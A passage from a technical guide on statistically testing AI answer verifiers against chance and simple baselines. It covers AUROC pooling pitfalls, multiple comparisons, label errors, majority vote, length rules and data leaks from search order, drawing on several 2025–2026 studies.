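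The binomial distribution assumes that every pool has the same chance of a hit. When pools differ in size or base rate, the number of hits follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, which gives each pool its own probability. A short program can compute this distribution one pool at a time, starting with a probability of 1 for zero hits. For each new pool, with probability q of a hit, the new probability of *j* hits is (1 − q) times the old probability of *j* hits, plus q times the old probability of *j* − 1 hits.

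Using the average chance for every pool gives the right expected number of hits but too wide a spread. Suppose ten pools of 100 have one correct candidate each and ten have sixteen. Random ordering has a 5% chance of a hit in each pool of the first kind and a 59% chance in each of the second, for an expected total of 6.4 hits. A verifier with ten hits has a p-value of 0.032 under the Poisson-binomial distribution. A binomial distribution with the average chance of 32% gives 0.072, so the lead would not appear significant at the 5% level.

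### How many problems a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real lead of a given size. A verifier whose true top-5 success rate is 30% gets eight or more hits in twenty pools only 23% of the time, so a twenty-pool test would usually miss its lead. Detecting that lead 80% of the time takes about 90 pools.

A measure that uses every correct candidate's position, such as AUROC, can need fewer pools. If the scores of correct and incorrect candidates follow two bell curves of equal width, 30% top-5 success corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.58, and a test on a little over 20 pools would detect that lead over chance 80% of the time. This advantage disappears if the verifier is good only at the top of the list, because performance there has little effect on AUROC.

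The table shows how the required AUROC depends on what is in each pool.

| Correct candidates | Incorrect candidates | Null standard deviation | AUROC needed, one pool | Mean AUROC needed, 20 pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.165 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 96 | 0.148 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 996 | 0.145 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 96 | 0.107 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 96 | 0.078 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Adding 900 incorrect candidates to the example pool barely reduces the standard deviation. The extra candidates give a more precise position for each correct candidate relative to the incorrect ones, but there are still only four positions to average. Even with unlimited incorrect candidates, the standard deviation would fall only to 1/√(12c), or 0.144. Doubling the number of correct candidates instead lowers it to 0.107.

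More problems help in the same way, since quadrupling the number of pools halves the lead a test requires. They also show whether the verifier works on more than one kind of problem, which extra correct candidates for the same problem can't do. For top-5 success, only more problems add evidence at a given success rate, because each pool gives one yes-or-no result regardless of its size.

### Recognising easy problems

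Many papers compute a single AUROC over the candidates for all problems. This compares each correct candidate with incorrect ones from other problems as well as its own. In a test with twenty pools like the example, only 5% of the comparisons are between candidates from the same pool.

A verifier can do well on the other 95% without being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. For example, a verifier could give a score of 1 to every candidate in the ten pools with sixteen correct candidates and 0 to every candidate in the ten pools with one. Its pooled AUROC would be 0.74, but all the candidates within each pool would be tied, so the scores wouldn't help the reviewer choose which to read.

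*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) shows that pooled AUROC is a weighted average of a within-problem and a between-problem part, and that any score that depends only on the problem has a within-problem AUROC of exactly 0.5. Bulut reconstructed a published finding that a language model's internal signals during the first few tokens of an attempt reveal whether the attempt will succeed. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, but the within-problem AUROC was 0.496.

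Studies on predicting which runs of an AI agent will fail have the same weakness. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a score based only on how often each task fails reached 0.945 with all tasks pooled, but 0.5 within tasks. Predictors that used information from the run itself reached 0.73 to 0.75 pooled, but at most 0.54 within tasks. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, found that methods for predicting whether a program is correct carried over from one benchmark to another largely because they identified problems on which the model tends to fail. The methods had limited ability to rank candidate programs for the same problem.

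Shuffling labels within each pool guards against this mistake even when the measure is pooled, as long as the tester compares the verifier's score with the scores from the shuffles and not with 0.5. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026) tests methods for inferring things about readers from their eye movements. In one task, labels were shuffled only within each computer program that people had read, so a signal that identified the program stayed predictive after every shuffle, with an average AUROC of 0.71 under the null.

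Search-engine research had a similar problem earlier. Carterette and Allan explain in *Research Methodology in Studies of Assessor Effort for Information Retrieval Evaluation* that studies that ranked search systems with few or no human judgments often assumed an uninformed method would have zero correlation with the true ranking. But other researchers had marked documents as relevant at random and still ranked the systems fairly well, because systems that retrieved popular documents scored higher under this method.

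The simplest protection is to compute the measure within each pool and then average. The chance value of AUROC is then 0.5 again.

### Choosing after seeing the results

A p-value is valid for a test chosen in advance. Suppose a tester tries ten prompts for a language-model judge on the same twenty pools, and the scores from all ten are unrelated to correctness and to each other. The best prompt gets seven or more hits about half the time and eight or more about a fifth of the time. If the tester reports only the best prompt, and it gets eight hits, the nominal p-value is 0.023 but the real false-alarm rate is 21%.

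Trying several values of k also raises the chance of a false positive, though by less than the same number of independent tests would, because a hit at k = 5 is also a hit at k = 10. In a single pool, a correct candidate at rank 1 gives p = 0.04 for top-1 success and p = 0.188 for top-5 success, so a tester who chooses k after seeing the results can choose the one that is significant.

The cleanest remedy is to make every choice on one set of problems and test once on another. Bulut wrote down the measures, the statistical model and the criterion for success, then evaluated the 17 held-back problems once. When there are too few problems to split, the tester can divide the 5% limit by the number of attempts (the Bonferroni correction). With ten prompts, each must reach p = 0.005, which takes ten hits out of twenty.

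This correction is stricter than necessary when the prompts give similar scores. A permutation test can account for the overlap. In each shuffle, the tester scores all ten prompts against the same shuffled labels and keeps the best score. The tester then compares the best real score with the best scores from the shuffles. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a related method, the Romano–Wolf procedure, for tests with at least 30 items. The number of comparisons grows quickly, and Arawjo points out that eight models with five prompts each make 780 possible pairings.

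A verifier's measured performance can also depend on which data are used to set its threshold. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how many incorrect solutions a verifier can reject while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones. With thresholds chosen on the test set, as in their main results, a vote among 16 verdicts from one language model rejected 38.4% of incorrect solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. When they set the threshold on 100 separate correct solutions instead, the vote rejected no incorrect solutions. Their own method, OSVerify, rose from 70.4% to 77.6% with the same change, so its advantage did not depend on choosing the threshold on the test set.

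The vote's collapse overstates the problem, because Nie and colleagues set the second threshold with a cautious rule that, for the vote, required more than 16 rejections out of 16, which is impossible. But the test set is also small. With 50 correct solutions, the 5% limit allows only two wrong rejections, so one unusual solution can move the threshold.

### Duplicates and mixed sources

The permutation test treats the candidates in a pool as interchangeable, an assumption that fails when some are near copies of others. Suppose the four correct candidates are the same proof with different wording, and the verifier gives all four the same score. The pool then effectively has one correct candidate, and a verifier whose scores are unrelated to correctness would pass the AUROC threshold of 0.74 about 26% of the time instead of 5%.

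Copies of incorrect candidates can also create a false lead. If the 96 incorrect candidates are twelve wrong proofs with eight copies each, and copies are ranked together, a wrong proof in first place fills the top five with its copies. The top five therefore includes a correct proof only when a correct proof ranks first. Four of the sixteen distinct proofs are correct, so chance rises from 18.8% to 25%, and eight hits in twenty pools have a p-value of 0.10 instead of 0.023.

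Keeping one copy of each proof and recounting N and c solves both problems. Somani (2026) took this approach in *PriorProof*, which asked mathematicians which of two formal proofs took the less standard route. They saw 100 pairs, but twelve pairs appeared three times each to check consistency, so Somani analysed the 76 distinct pairs.

Sometimes a verifier's scores predict correctness for a trivial reason. In the Putnam set that Nie and colleagues used, the correct solutions are official ones and the incorrect ones came from AI models, so a verifier could beat chance by recognising the writer's style. Pools that mix the outputs of stronger and weaker models have the same problem. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) compared ways to predict which runs of coding agents would fail. Among runs on the same issue, knowing only which model produced a run gave an AUROC of 0.72, while predictors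 based on the run itself reached 0.60 to 0.61. An ordinary permutation test can't detect this problem, because its null hypothesis, that scores are unrelated to correctness, is false. Shuffling labels separately among each model's candidates does detect it, because this preserves each model's success rate.

### Wrong labels

Random labeling errors usually make a verifier look worse than it is, and when few candidates are correct, even a low error rate lowers its measured score a lot. If a grader wrongly passes 2% of incorrect candidates, the example pool will have about two incorrect candidates labeled as correct, in addition to the four that really are. A verifier with a true AUROC of 0.80 would then have a measured AUROC of about 0.70.

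Label errors are more dangerous when the verifier makes the same mistakes. Suppose the verifier also judges the two wrongly passed candidates to be correct, ranks them first, and orders the rest at random. The test records a top-5 success every time. But only the other three candidates in the top five could be correct, so the reviewer finds a correct one in 12% of pools, which is worse than chance.

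This can easily happen when one language model labels the candidates and another ranks them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language-model judges 84 items that one automatic grader had confidently gotten wrong. Of their 252 verdicts, 218 repeated the mistake, against an expected 121. One possible reason is that the grading criteria clearly supported one answer and the human label gave another, so some of these mistakes may be errors in the labels.

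A labelling model that usually agrees with people can still lead a test to find a difference where none exists. Arawjo simulated comparisons with no true difference, and for many measures of agreement on five-point ratings, these false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers call almost perfect. With yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduced false positives but didn't eliminate them. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, in which people label a random sample of the items and the analysis uses those labels to correct the model's bias. The minimum is 15 human labels, but at a base rate of 4%, a random sample of 15 candidates contains no correct ones more than half the time, so a test like the example would need many more. The human labels must also be sampled from the whole pool, but some published evaluations have them only for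 candidates that the verifier accepted.

### How large the lead is

Even a small lead over chance can have a small p-value. Over 5,000 pools like the example, a verifier with 20.3% top-5 success has a p-value of about 0.004, but it helps the reviewer on only one or two more problems per hundred than chance would, a normalised gain of 2%.

A confidence interval gives the range of leads that fit the data. Eight hits in twenty pools is a success rate of 40% and a lead of 21 points. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions from small samples, runs from 22% to 61%. Subtracting the chance value gives a lead between 3 and 43 points, or a normalised gain between 4% and 52%. The verifier is probably better than chance, but twenty pools are too few to tell whether it is slightly better or much better.

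For other measures, or pools with different chance values, the usual method is the bootstrap. The tester randomly draws as many pools as the original test had, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, then computes the verifier's average lead over chance using each drawn pool's own chance value. The tester repeats both steps a few thousand times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting averages.

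The draw has to take whole pools because a verifier that understands one problem will tend to score all the candidates for it well. A hundred candidates for one problem therefore provide much less information than one candidate for each of a hundred problems. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates the loss with a standard formula, the design effect: 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of items in a group and ICC is the correlation between items within a group. With 100 candidates per pool and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so 2,000 candidates provide about as much information as 183 independent ones. In that paper, grouping the questions of a large benchmark by subject gave a median design effect of 1.88 and a maximum of 31.5.

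Ignoring such effects makes results look more precise than they are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions. It cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

Resampling pools doesn't make up for a small test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that bootstrapping whole groups understates the uncertainty when there are few groups. In simulations with fewer than 100 items, Arawjo found that most bootstrap intervals were too narrow, and advises against using them at that size. A bootstrap interval from twenty pools therefore probably understates the uncertainty.

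Intervals are also the best protection against reading too much into a non-significant result. When Bulut added early signals from the model's run to a prediction based on the question alone, AUROC on the held-out problems rose by 0.026, with an interval from −0.054 to 0.167. The gain was not significant, but as Bulut acknowledges, the data don't exclude a moderate effect.

### Comparing two verifiers

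Suppose verifier A gets eight hits in twenty pools and verifier B gets four. A is significantly better than chance, but B is not (p = 0.53). This doesn't mean that A is significantly better than B.

Since both verifiers ranked the same pools, a paired test can ignore the pools on which they agree. McNemar's test compares the number of pools where only A succeeded with the number where only B did. If the verifiers are equally good, A and B are equally likely to be the one that succeeded in each of these pools. The evidence for A is strongest if A succeeded wherever B did, which leaves four pools where only A succeeded. The chance that four fair coin tosses all land on the same side is 0.125, so even then the difference is not significant. Arawjo prefers the mid-p test, a less conservative version that counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives a p-value of 0.063.

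Somani used McNemar's test to compare how well a scoring method and a language model judged which of two proofs was less standard. The model agreed with the mathematicians on 60 of the 76 pairs and the scoring method on 53. Only the model agreed with them on 15 pairs, and only the scoring method did on 8, which gives p = 0.21.

For AUROC or average precision, the tester subtracts one verifier's score from the other's in each pool and averages the differences. Randomly swapping the verifiers' names within each pool and recomputing the average, thousands of times, gives the null distribution. Pairing helps because a hard pool usually lowers both scores, and subtracting cancels most of that effect. If the two verifiers' scores vary equally from pool to pool and have a correlation of 0.5, a paired test needs a quarter as many pools in total as a test that gives each verifier its own set.

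Language-model judges add further noise because they can return different verdicts on the same candidate. In Somani's study, two runs with identical settings disagreed on 17 of the 100 presentations. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that averaging over repeated runs can let paired comparisons detect differences several times smaller. For a verifier, this means scoring each candidate several times, which takes more computing time but no extra work from the reviewer.

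## Simple rankings that already beat random order

A verifier can beat random ordering without judging correctness if its scores follow a property that correct candidates tend to share, such as length. Suppose three of the four correct candidates in the example are among the 20 shortest. A reviewer who picks five of those 20 at random finds a correct one 60% of the time. A verifier with 50% top-5 success on such pools would be far above the 18.8% of random ordering, but it would do worse than picking at random from the 20 shortest candidates.

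A harder test compares the verifier with the strongest simple rule available, on the same pools and with the same k. The normalised gain is calculated as before, but with the rule's success rate replacing that of random ordering. A verifier with 70% top-5 success achieves 63% of the possible improvement over random ordering, but only 25% of the possible improvement over this length rule. Because the verifier and the rule rank the same pools, the comparison needs a paired test.

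### Majority vote

Majority vote returns the most common final answer among the candidates. It works because correct attempts all reach the same answer, while different mistakes often lead to different answers. Sorting the candidates by how many others share their answer turns the vote into a ranking.

When correct answers are common, a vote that picks the most common answer is hard to beat. In *Weak Discriminative Verification Enables Strong Test-time Scaling*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues took 32 solutions per problem from a 32-billion-parameter model and compared a vote with a smaller verifier model that they had trained to score solutions. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, a random solution was right 67.0% of the time, the verifier's top-ranked solution 79.3% and the winner of the vote 83.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the verifier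 did slightly better than the vote, at 65.1% against 63.5%.

A verifier that is less accurate than a vote may still be worth combining with it. Montgomery and colleagues averaged the verifier's scores over all solutions with the same answer, then subtracted a penalty that was larger for rarer answers. This raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME to 86.5%, so the verifier's scores contained some information missing from the vote counts.

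Ranking by votes does harm when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose the 100 candidates in the example have short final answers, and the four correct ones agree. One wrong answer occurs 40 times, another 20 times and another 10 times, and the remaining 26 candidates each give a different wrong answer. Sorting by votes fills the top five with copies of the most common wrong answer, so the reviewer always fails, whereas a random order would sometimes succeed. She can fix this by reading only one candidate for each answer, starting with the most common. The correct answer is then fourth, within her limit of five.

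Free-form proofs have no final answer to count, so a vote on them is undefined. Grouping the proofs by their main idea would require judging whether two proofs share an idea, and a model that judges this is itself a kind of verifier. Programs are easier to group, because a tester can run them all on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

### When the correct answers are the minority

Separating pools of samples by whether most are correct shows where a verifier improves on a vote. Korman (2026) did this for two tasks, Countdown and GSM8K, in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*. In Countdown, the task is to write an arithmetic expression that combines four given numbers to reach a target. GSM8K is the set of school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021.

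Korman first trained a small language model to solve the problems, then trained a second "inverse" model to reconstruct the solver's reasoning from the problem and the final answer. To verify a candidate solution, the inverse model computes how probable the candidate's reasoning is, given the candidate's own answer. Training the inverse model widened the gap in this probability between correct and incorrect attempts.

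The solver made 32 attempts at each problem, and Korman tested selection only on mixed pools, those with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt. The results therefore compare selection rules and do not measure the success rate of the whole system. The table shows how often each rule's single choice was correct.

| Selection rule | Countdown (3,483 pools) | GSM8K (472 pools) |
|---|---|---|
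| Inverse model | 96.9% | 76.5% |
| Shortest reasoning | 86.9% | 69.9% |
| Solver's own probability | 75.7% | 63.1% |
| Majority vote | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Random | 56.1% | 63.8% |

On Countdown, the inverse model beats random choice by 41 points, the vote by 22, and picking the shortest reasoning by 10. The abstract gives only the comparison with the vote, although picking the shortest reasoning is a stronger rule on this task. On GSM8K, the vote is the strongest simple rule, and the inverse model beats it by about one point, which Korman considers within the noise.

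Splitting the pools changes the picture for GSM8K.

| Pools | Number | Inverse model | Majority vote | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, correct minority | 1,387 | 92.9% | 38.8% | 19.6% |
| Countdown, correct majority | 2,096 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 81.6% |
| GSM8K, correct minority | 141 | 38.3% | 19.3% | 21.7% |
| GSM8K, correct majority | 331 | 92.7% | 99.7% | 84.8% |

On GSM8K, the inverse model solves about 27 more problems than the majority vote when correct attempts are the minority, and about 23 fewer when they are the majority. Montgomery and colleagues write that to beat a vote, a verifier has to agree with the majority when it is right and find the correct minority when the majority is wrong. The inverse model often does the second, which is harder, on GSM8K, but it loses most of that gain by overruling correct majorities, so neither effect is visible in the overall average.

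On Countdown's minority pools, a vote succeeds 38.8% of the time and random choice 19.6%, which contradicts Korman's claim that a vote is by construction no better than random on such pools. The most common answer can be correct even when fewer than half of the attempts are, if the wrong answers are scattered widely enough. On GSM8K the vote falls below random, but only by 2.4 points over 141 problems.

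Even the minority pools are easier than the example. On Countdown, about 20% of their attempts are correct, five times the example's base rate. The reviewer also can't tell in advance which kind of pool she has.

### The generator's own probability

A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment as it writes. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities over a candidate output gives a score with almost no extra computation. The average is better than the total, which falls with every added word and so mostly favors short outputs.

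Ranking by this score puts the model's most typical outputs first, which helps when typical outputs are correct. In the example pool, 96 of the 100 outputs are wrong, so being typical is doubtful evidence that an output is correct. In Korman's mixed pools, ranking by the solver's own probability beat random choice by almost 20 points on Countdown but was slightly worse than random on GSM8K.

Results also depend on the model. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepConf, which uses a model's confidence to rerank its attempts. On the 2025 AIME, DeepConf reached 86.7% with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 75.8% for a random attempt. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reached 30.0%, compared with 35.0% for a random attempt. That shortfall is less than two of the competition's 30 problems and may be noise, but the result is not evidence that confidence helps with the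 smaller model.

### Output length

Sorting by length requires no model. Shortest-first works well on Countdown because, as Korman explains, a model that is going wrong often tries one idea after another, which makes the attempt long. Many systems also limit output length, and an attempt that reaches the limit is long and unfinished. On GSM8K, the same rule is only 6 points better than random choice and does worse than the vote.

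Whether it works better to rank shorter or longer answers first can change from task to task. A scoring model may also be biased toward certain lengths. Liang and colleagues note that verbose wrong answers often score higher than terse correct ones. A tester should therefore try both shortest-first and longest-first, choose between them on a separate set of problems, and check how closely the verifier's scores follow length.

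In a further comparison, Korman stopped sampling as soon as an attempt passed a threshold. With about two attempts per problem on Countdown, the inverse model's choices were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% for a rule that accepted the first sufficiently short attempt. The inverse model stayed ahead at every budget, and Korman concludes that its advantage does not come from length. The result shows only that length alone can't explain the scores, which could still depend partly on it. A more direct check would compare correct and incorrect candidates of about the same length.

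### A cheaper judge with the same compute

Some judges return a score in a single pass, while others write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which takes much longer. Montgomery and colleagues found that generating eight solutions to an AIME problem took about 397 seconds on one graphics processor. Scoring all eight with their small trained verifier took 4 seconds, but checking each one twice with a reasoning judge took 1,060 seconds.

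A fair test gives the reasoning judge and the small verifier the same compute. In the time a processor takes to generate eight solutions and run the reasoning judge on them, it could generate 32 solutions and score them all with the small verifier. With less than about 20 minutes per problem, the small verifier combined with vote counts beat the reasoning judge by as much as 10%. The reasoning judge did better only when there was enough time per problem that generating more solutions helped little.

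The reviewer in the example already has her pool, so she can't use the saved compute on more candidates. At the measured rates, scoring her 100 candidates would take under a minute with the small verifier and more than three hours with the reasoning judge. Two reasonable alternatives to the reasoning judge are to average many scores per candidate from a faster judge, or to have a faster verifier pick 20 candidates for the reasoning judge to score. If the shortlist gives the same top-5 success as scoring all 100, running the reasoning judge on the other 80 was unnecessary.

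On the AIME problems, the small verifier used alone soon stopped gaining accuracy as the number of solutions grew, and it fell behind the vote. A small verifier is therefore a weak baseline for a large pool of solutions unless the tester combines it with the vote counts.

### Guessing without reading the question

Even the correct answers in the pool sometimes involve little reasoning. Researchers who study repeated sampling call average pass@k "coverage", and it can rise sharply with k. An earlier study found that Pythia-160M, a very small language model, solved 0.27% of problems from the MATH benchmark with one attempt per problem and 57% with 10,000.

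In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) suspected that lucky guesses explained part of such gains. They listed the k most common answers in the benchmark's training set and submitted the same list for every test problem. This baseline needs no language model and does not depend on the question. They then computed each model's normalised gain, using the list's coverage as the baseline instead of that of random ordering, and 100% as the ceiling. On 128 MATH problems, every Pythia model did worse than the list, including those whose ordinary coverage had risen substantially.

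Stronger models beat the list by less than their coverage suggests. With 1,000 attempts, Llama-3-70B had at least one correct answer for 97% of the problems, while the list covered 73%. Ten attempts from the model followed by 990 guesses from the list covered 91%, so replacing those guesses with 990 more attempts from the model added only 6 points. On a set of factual questions, where the list contained common answers for each type of question, the list beat the models when many attempts were allowed.

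The list has one advantage in this comparison, which is that its guesses are all different. A model repeats many of its answers, so 1,000 attempts may contain far fewer than 1,000 distinct ones. Some answer formats also have so few possible answers that a list can cover them all. An AIME answer, for example, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 different guesses in that range are certain to include it.

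A test that labels solutions by their final answers counts lucky guesses as correct. Yona and colleagues inspected ten Pythia-12B solutions that ended in the right answer and found wrong reasoning in nine. Such a test would penalise a verifier for rejecting those nine and reward one that gave high scores to common answers. Ranking the solutions by how often their answers occur in a training set shows how well a verifier could score just by preferring common answers. This ranking works only for tasks with short answers that recur across problems, so it can't be used for proofs.

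### A perfect score from the order of the search

The way a system records its candidates can also indicate which are correct. *LEANPOLISH* (Bourigault, 2026) describes a program that shortens proofs written in Lean. Wherever a step completes part of a proof, the program tries to replace that step with a shorter one from a fixed list of 15 tactics, which are commands that make Lean carry out a piece of reasoning. It tries the tactics in order and stops at the first that works.

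If the first three tactics fail and the fourth succeeds, the log contains three failures and one success, and the other 11 tactics never run. Each log entry looks like a small pool with one correct candidate, so it seems suitable for training and testing a verifier. Bourigault trained a ranking model on 54,375 pairs from such logs and tested it on 718 groups from other proofs. The model ranked the successful tactic first in all 718. Random choice would have picked it 21.8% of the time, and ranking by an untrained model's probabilities put it first 34.6% of the time.

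However, choosing the last tactic tried also succeeds in all 718 groups. The search stopped at its first success, so the successful tactic always comes last. This rule uses no information about the proof, so the ranking model's perfect score is no evidence that it can identify which tactic suits a proof.

A permutation test would not have caught this, because the ranking model really did beat chance. Any search that stops at its first success and keeps the failed attempts has the same leak. For example, if an agent rewrites a program until the tests pass, the last version in the log is the one that passes.

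To remove the leak, Bourigault made the search continue through the whole menu after a success. The complete pools include alternatives from later in the menu, so being last no longer identifies the winner. Several tactics may work in the same place, so the target became the shortest working replacement that follows the program's rules on which tactics may replace which. Of 6,641 new test pools, 2,388 had an acceptable replacement. The table shows how often each method chose the best candidate in those pools.

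| Method | Best candidate chosen |
|---|---|
| Last in the menu | 0.0% |
| Shortest text | 5.8% |
| Random | 8.2% |
| First in the menu | 11.6% |
| Fixed prior for each tactic | 22.6% |
| Best untrained model's probability | 36.9% |
| Trained ranking model, proof goal hidden | 51.0% |
| Trained ranking model | 70.1% |
| Run the tactics in order and take the first that works | 76.9% |

The last-in-menu rule fell from 100% to 0%. The ranking model scored 70.1%, with a 95% interval from 66.3% to 73.9%, so it learned something useful once the training data contained complete pools. The fall from 100% to 70.1% doesn't measure the size of the leak, because the target and the pools both changed.

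Sorting by length did worse than random order, even though the target is the shortest acceptable candidate, because a short tactic is useless if it doesn't work. Running the tactics with Lean in menu order and stopping at the first acceptable one beat the trained model. When a task has a reliable checker that takes little compute, running that checker directly is one of the baselines a verifier has to beat.

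Another shortcut appears in the study's test of models that write the replacement themselves. At 558 of 1,406 places in the test proofs, the right edit was to delete something, and at each one the prompt showed a marker in place of a proof goal. A rule that deleted whenever the marker appeared got all 558 right. On one set of competition proofs, this rule saved 90% as much text as the best trained model. Bourigault therefore reports the remaining places separately, where that model's success rate ranged from 49% to 79%, depending on the set of proofs.

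Good performance on one kind of pool also doesn't guarantee good performance on another. When Bourigault used a trained ranking model to choose among four edits sampled from a language model, its choices saved slightly less text than random choices would have.

### Scores that only recognise easy problems

A verifier that only recognises easy problems can have a high AUROC when all problems are pooled, as the earlier example with twenty pools showed. Its pooled AUROC can even be higher than that of a verifier that ranks every pool perfectly. For example, suppose there are four problems with ten candidates each. Two are easy, with nine correct candidates each, and two are hard, with one each.

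Verifier A gives every candidate for an easy problem a score of 0.9 and every candidate for a hard one 0.1. If it accepts scores above 0.5, it judges 36 of the 40 candidates correctly, an accuracy of 90%. Its scores also match the true probabilities, since 90% of the candidates that score 0.9 are correct. But it gives all ten candidates for each problem the same score, so it can't rank them.

Verifier B ranks the ten candidates for each problem perfectly, then scores them from 10 for the best down to 1 for the worst. It doesn't adjust the scores for how hard the problem is.

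| Verifier | AUROC, all problems pooled | Average AUROC within problems | Top-1 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: recognises easy problems | 0.90 | 0.50 | 50% |
| B: ranks each pool perfectly | 0.68 | 1.00 | 100% |

The pooled AUROC is much higher for A, the useless verifier, than for B, the perfect one. B can give a wrong candidate for a hard problem a 9 and a correct candidate for an easy problem a 2, which lowers its pooled AUROC even though no reviewer would need to choose between those two candidates. A would be useful only for deciding which problem to work on first.

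Published results for a single verifier can show a similar mismatch. CLUE, proposed by Liang and colleagues, compares a model's internal activity during an attempt with averages from past correct and incorrect attempts. They tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions to AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Its pooled accuracy was higher for 2025 (85.2%) than for 2024 (80.9%), but it ranked attempts within pools much better for 2024. Its top choice for 2024 was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 45.0% for random choice and 76.7% for an oracle, a normalised gain of 68%. For 2025 the three figures were 40.0%, 35.0% and 63.3%, a gain of only 18%.

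This difference does not prove that CLUE relied on difficulty in 2025. Each competition has only 30 problems, so chance could explain much of the difference, and CLUE uses slightly different scores to classify attempts and to rank them. But someone who saw only the pooled accuracies would have been wrong about which year had the better ranking.

### Controls that expose shortcuts

Hiding the question tests whether a verifier uses it, because a verifier that ranks answers equally well without the question must be relying on something else. In Bourigault's complete pools, removing the proof goal lowered the ranking model's success from 70.1% to 51.0%. The drop was significant on two of the three sources of test proofs. The model did use the goal, but it kept more than two-thirds of its lead over random choice without it. This may not be a flaw, because some tactics work often enough to be sensible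 guesses for any goal.

The opposite control shows the verifier only the problem and hides the candidate. Any pooled accuracy that remains comes from recognising easy problems. For free-form proofs, the results of hiding the problem are harder to interpret, because the proof may restate the problem and some errors are visible without seeing the problem.

Reversing the presentation order tests judges that compare candidates directly. A judge that always prefers the first candidate will appear perfect if the test file always lists the correct one first, and will fail every time when the order is reversed. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses reversal in a system that improves its own checking procedure as it works. A reviewing model compares the reports from the old and new procedures in both orders, and the new procedure replaces the old only if its report wins both times.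 In a test of a judge, the same rule turns a preference for the first position into a tie. The share of verdicts that change under reversal is also worth reporting, because it shows how much the judge depends on position.

Shuffling the display would not have fixed the original LeanPolish test. The menu of tactics always had the same order, so a tactic's name was enough to tell how late the search had tried it. A tester who reorders candidates also has to check their text for clues to the old order, such as timestamps, version numbers or remarks about earlier failures.

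Technical failures need their own category, separate from low scores and rejections. The system in *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) searched for a proof of an open problem in coding theory and required three language models to approve each claimed proof. Of the 36 reviews, eight contained no readable verdict and two were errors from the service that ran the model, but the system stored all ten as rejections. These failures made approval impossible in 10 of the 12 rounds of review, and the records looked the same as if all three models had read the proof and rejected it.

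Failed calls can give a judge a false lead over chance in a ranking test. Suppose a judge tends to time out on long candidates and the software records each timeout as a score of zero. If the incorrect candidates are longer, the timeouts push them to the bottom, and the judge gets credit for unintentionally ranking by length. The same timeouts can make a good judge rank worse than random order when the correct candidates are longer. Bourigault's complete pools avoid this by recording timeouts separately from tactics that Lean rejected. For a judge, the tester can retry the failed calls, report how many candidates never received a verdict, and check whether those candidates are unusually long or likely to be correct.

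## Verifiers that accept or reject, and the effect of a larger pool

The chance baseline for a verifier that ranks candidates is a random ordering of the pool. When a verifier only accepts or rejects candidates, the baseline is a grader whose verdicts are unrelated to whether each candidate is correct.

### Grading without reading

The simplest verifiers of this kind reject everything, accept everything, or accept a fixed share of candidates at random. A verifier that accepts 15% at random accepts, on average, 15% of the correct candidates and 15% of the incorrect ones, so its TPR equals its FPR. The two rates are also equal for a verifier that rejects everything (both 0%) or accepts everything (both 100%). A verifier beats chance only if its TPR is higher than its FPR.

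The accuracy expected by chance depends on the share of candidates that are correct and the share the grader accepts. If a share p are correct, a grader that accepts a share q at random judges pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of them correctly. In the example, this ranges from 4% for accepting everything to 96% for rejecting everything. A verifier should therefore be compared with a grader that always gives whichever verdict is right more often. That grader's accuracy is 50% only when half the candidates are correct.

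Balanced accuracy removes this dependence on the base rate. It is the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR, so the correct and incorrect groups count equally whatever their sizes, and every verifier whose TPR equals its FPR scores 50%. The verifier that accepts 3 of the 4 correct candidates and 12 of the 96 incorrect ones has a balanced accuracy of (75% + 87.5%)/2, or 81%. Its AUROC was also 0.81 when tied pairs counted as half a win, because the two measures are always equal for a verifier that gives only two verdicts.

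Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 for comparing human raters, makes a different correction. It compares the verifier's accuracy with that of a random grader that accepts the same number of candidates:

kappa = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy).

The verifier in the example accepts 15 candidates and has an accuracy of 87%. A grader that accepted 15 at random would have an average accuracy of 82.2%. Kappa is the verifier's gain in accuracy over this grader divided by the largest possible gain, which is 4.8/17.8, or 0.27.

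| Grader | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 96% | 50% | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 4% | 50% | 0 |
| Accepts 15% at random | 15% | 15% | 82% | 50% | 0 |
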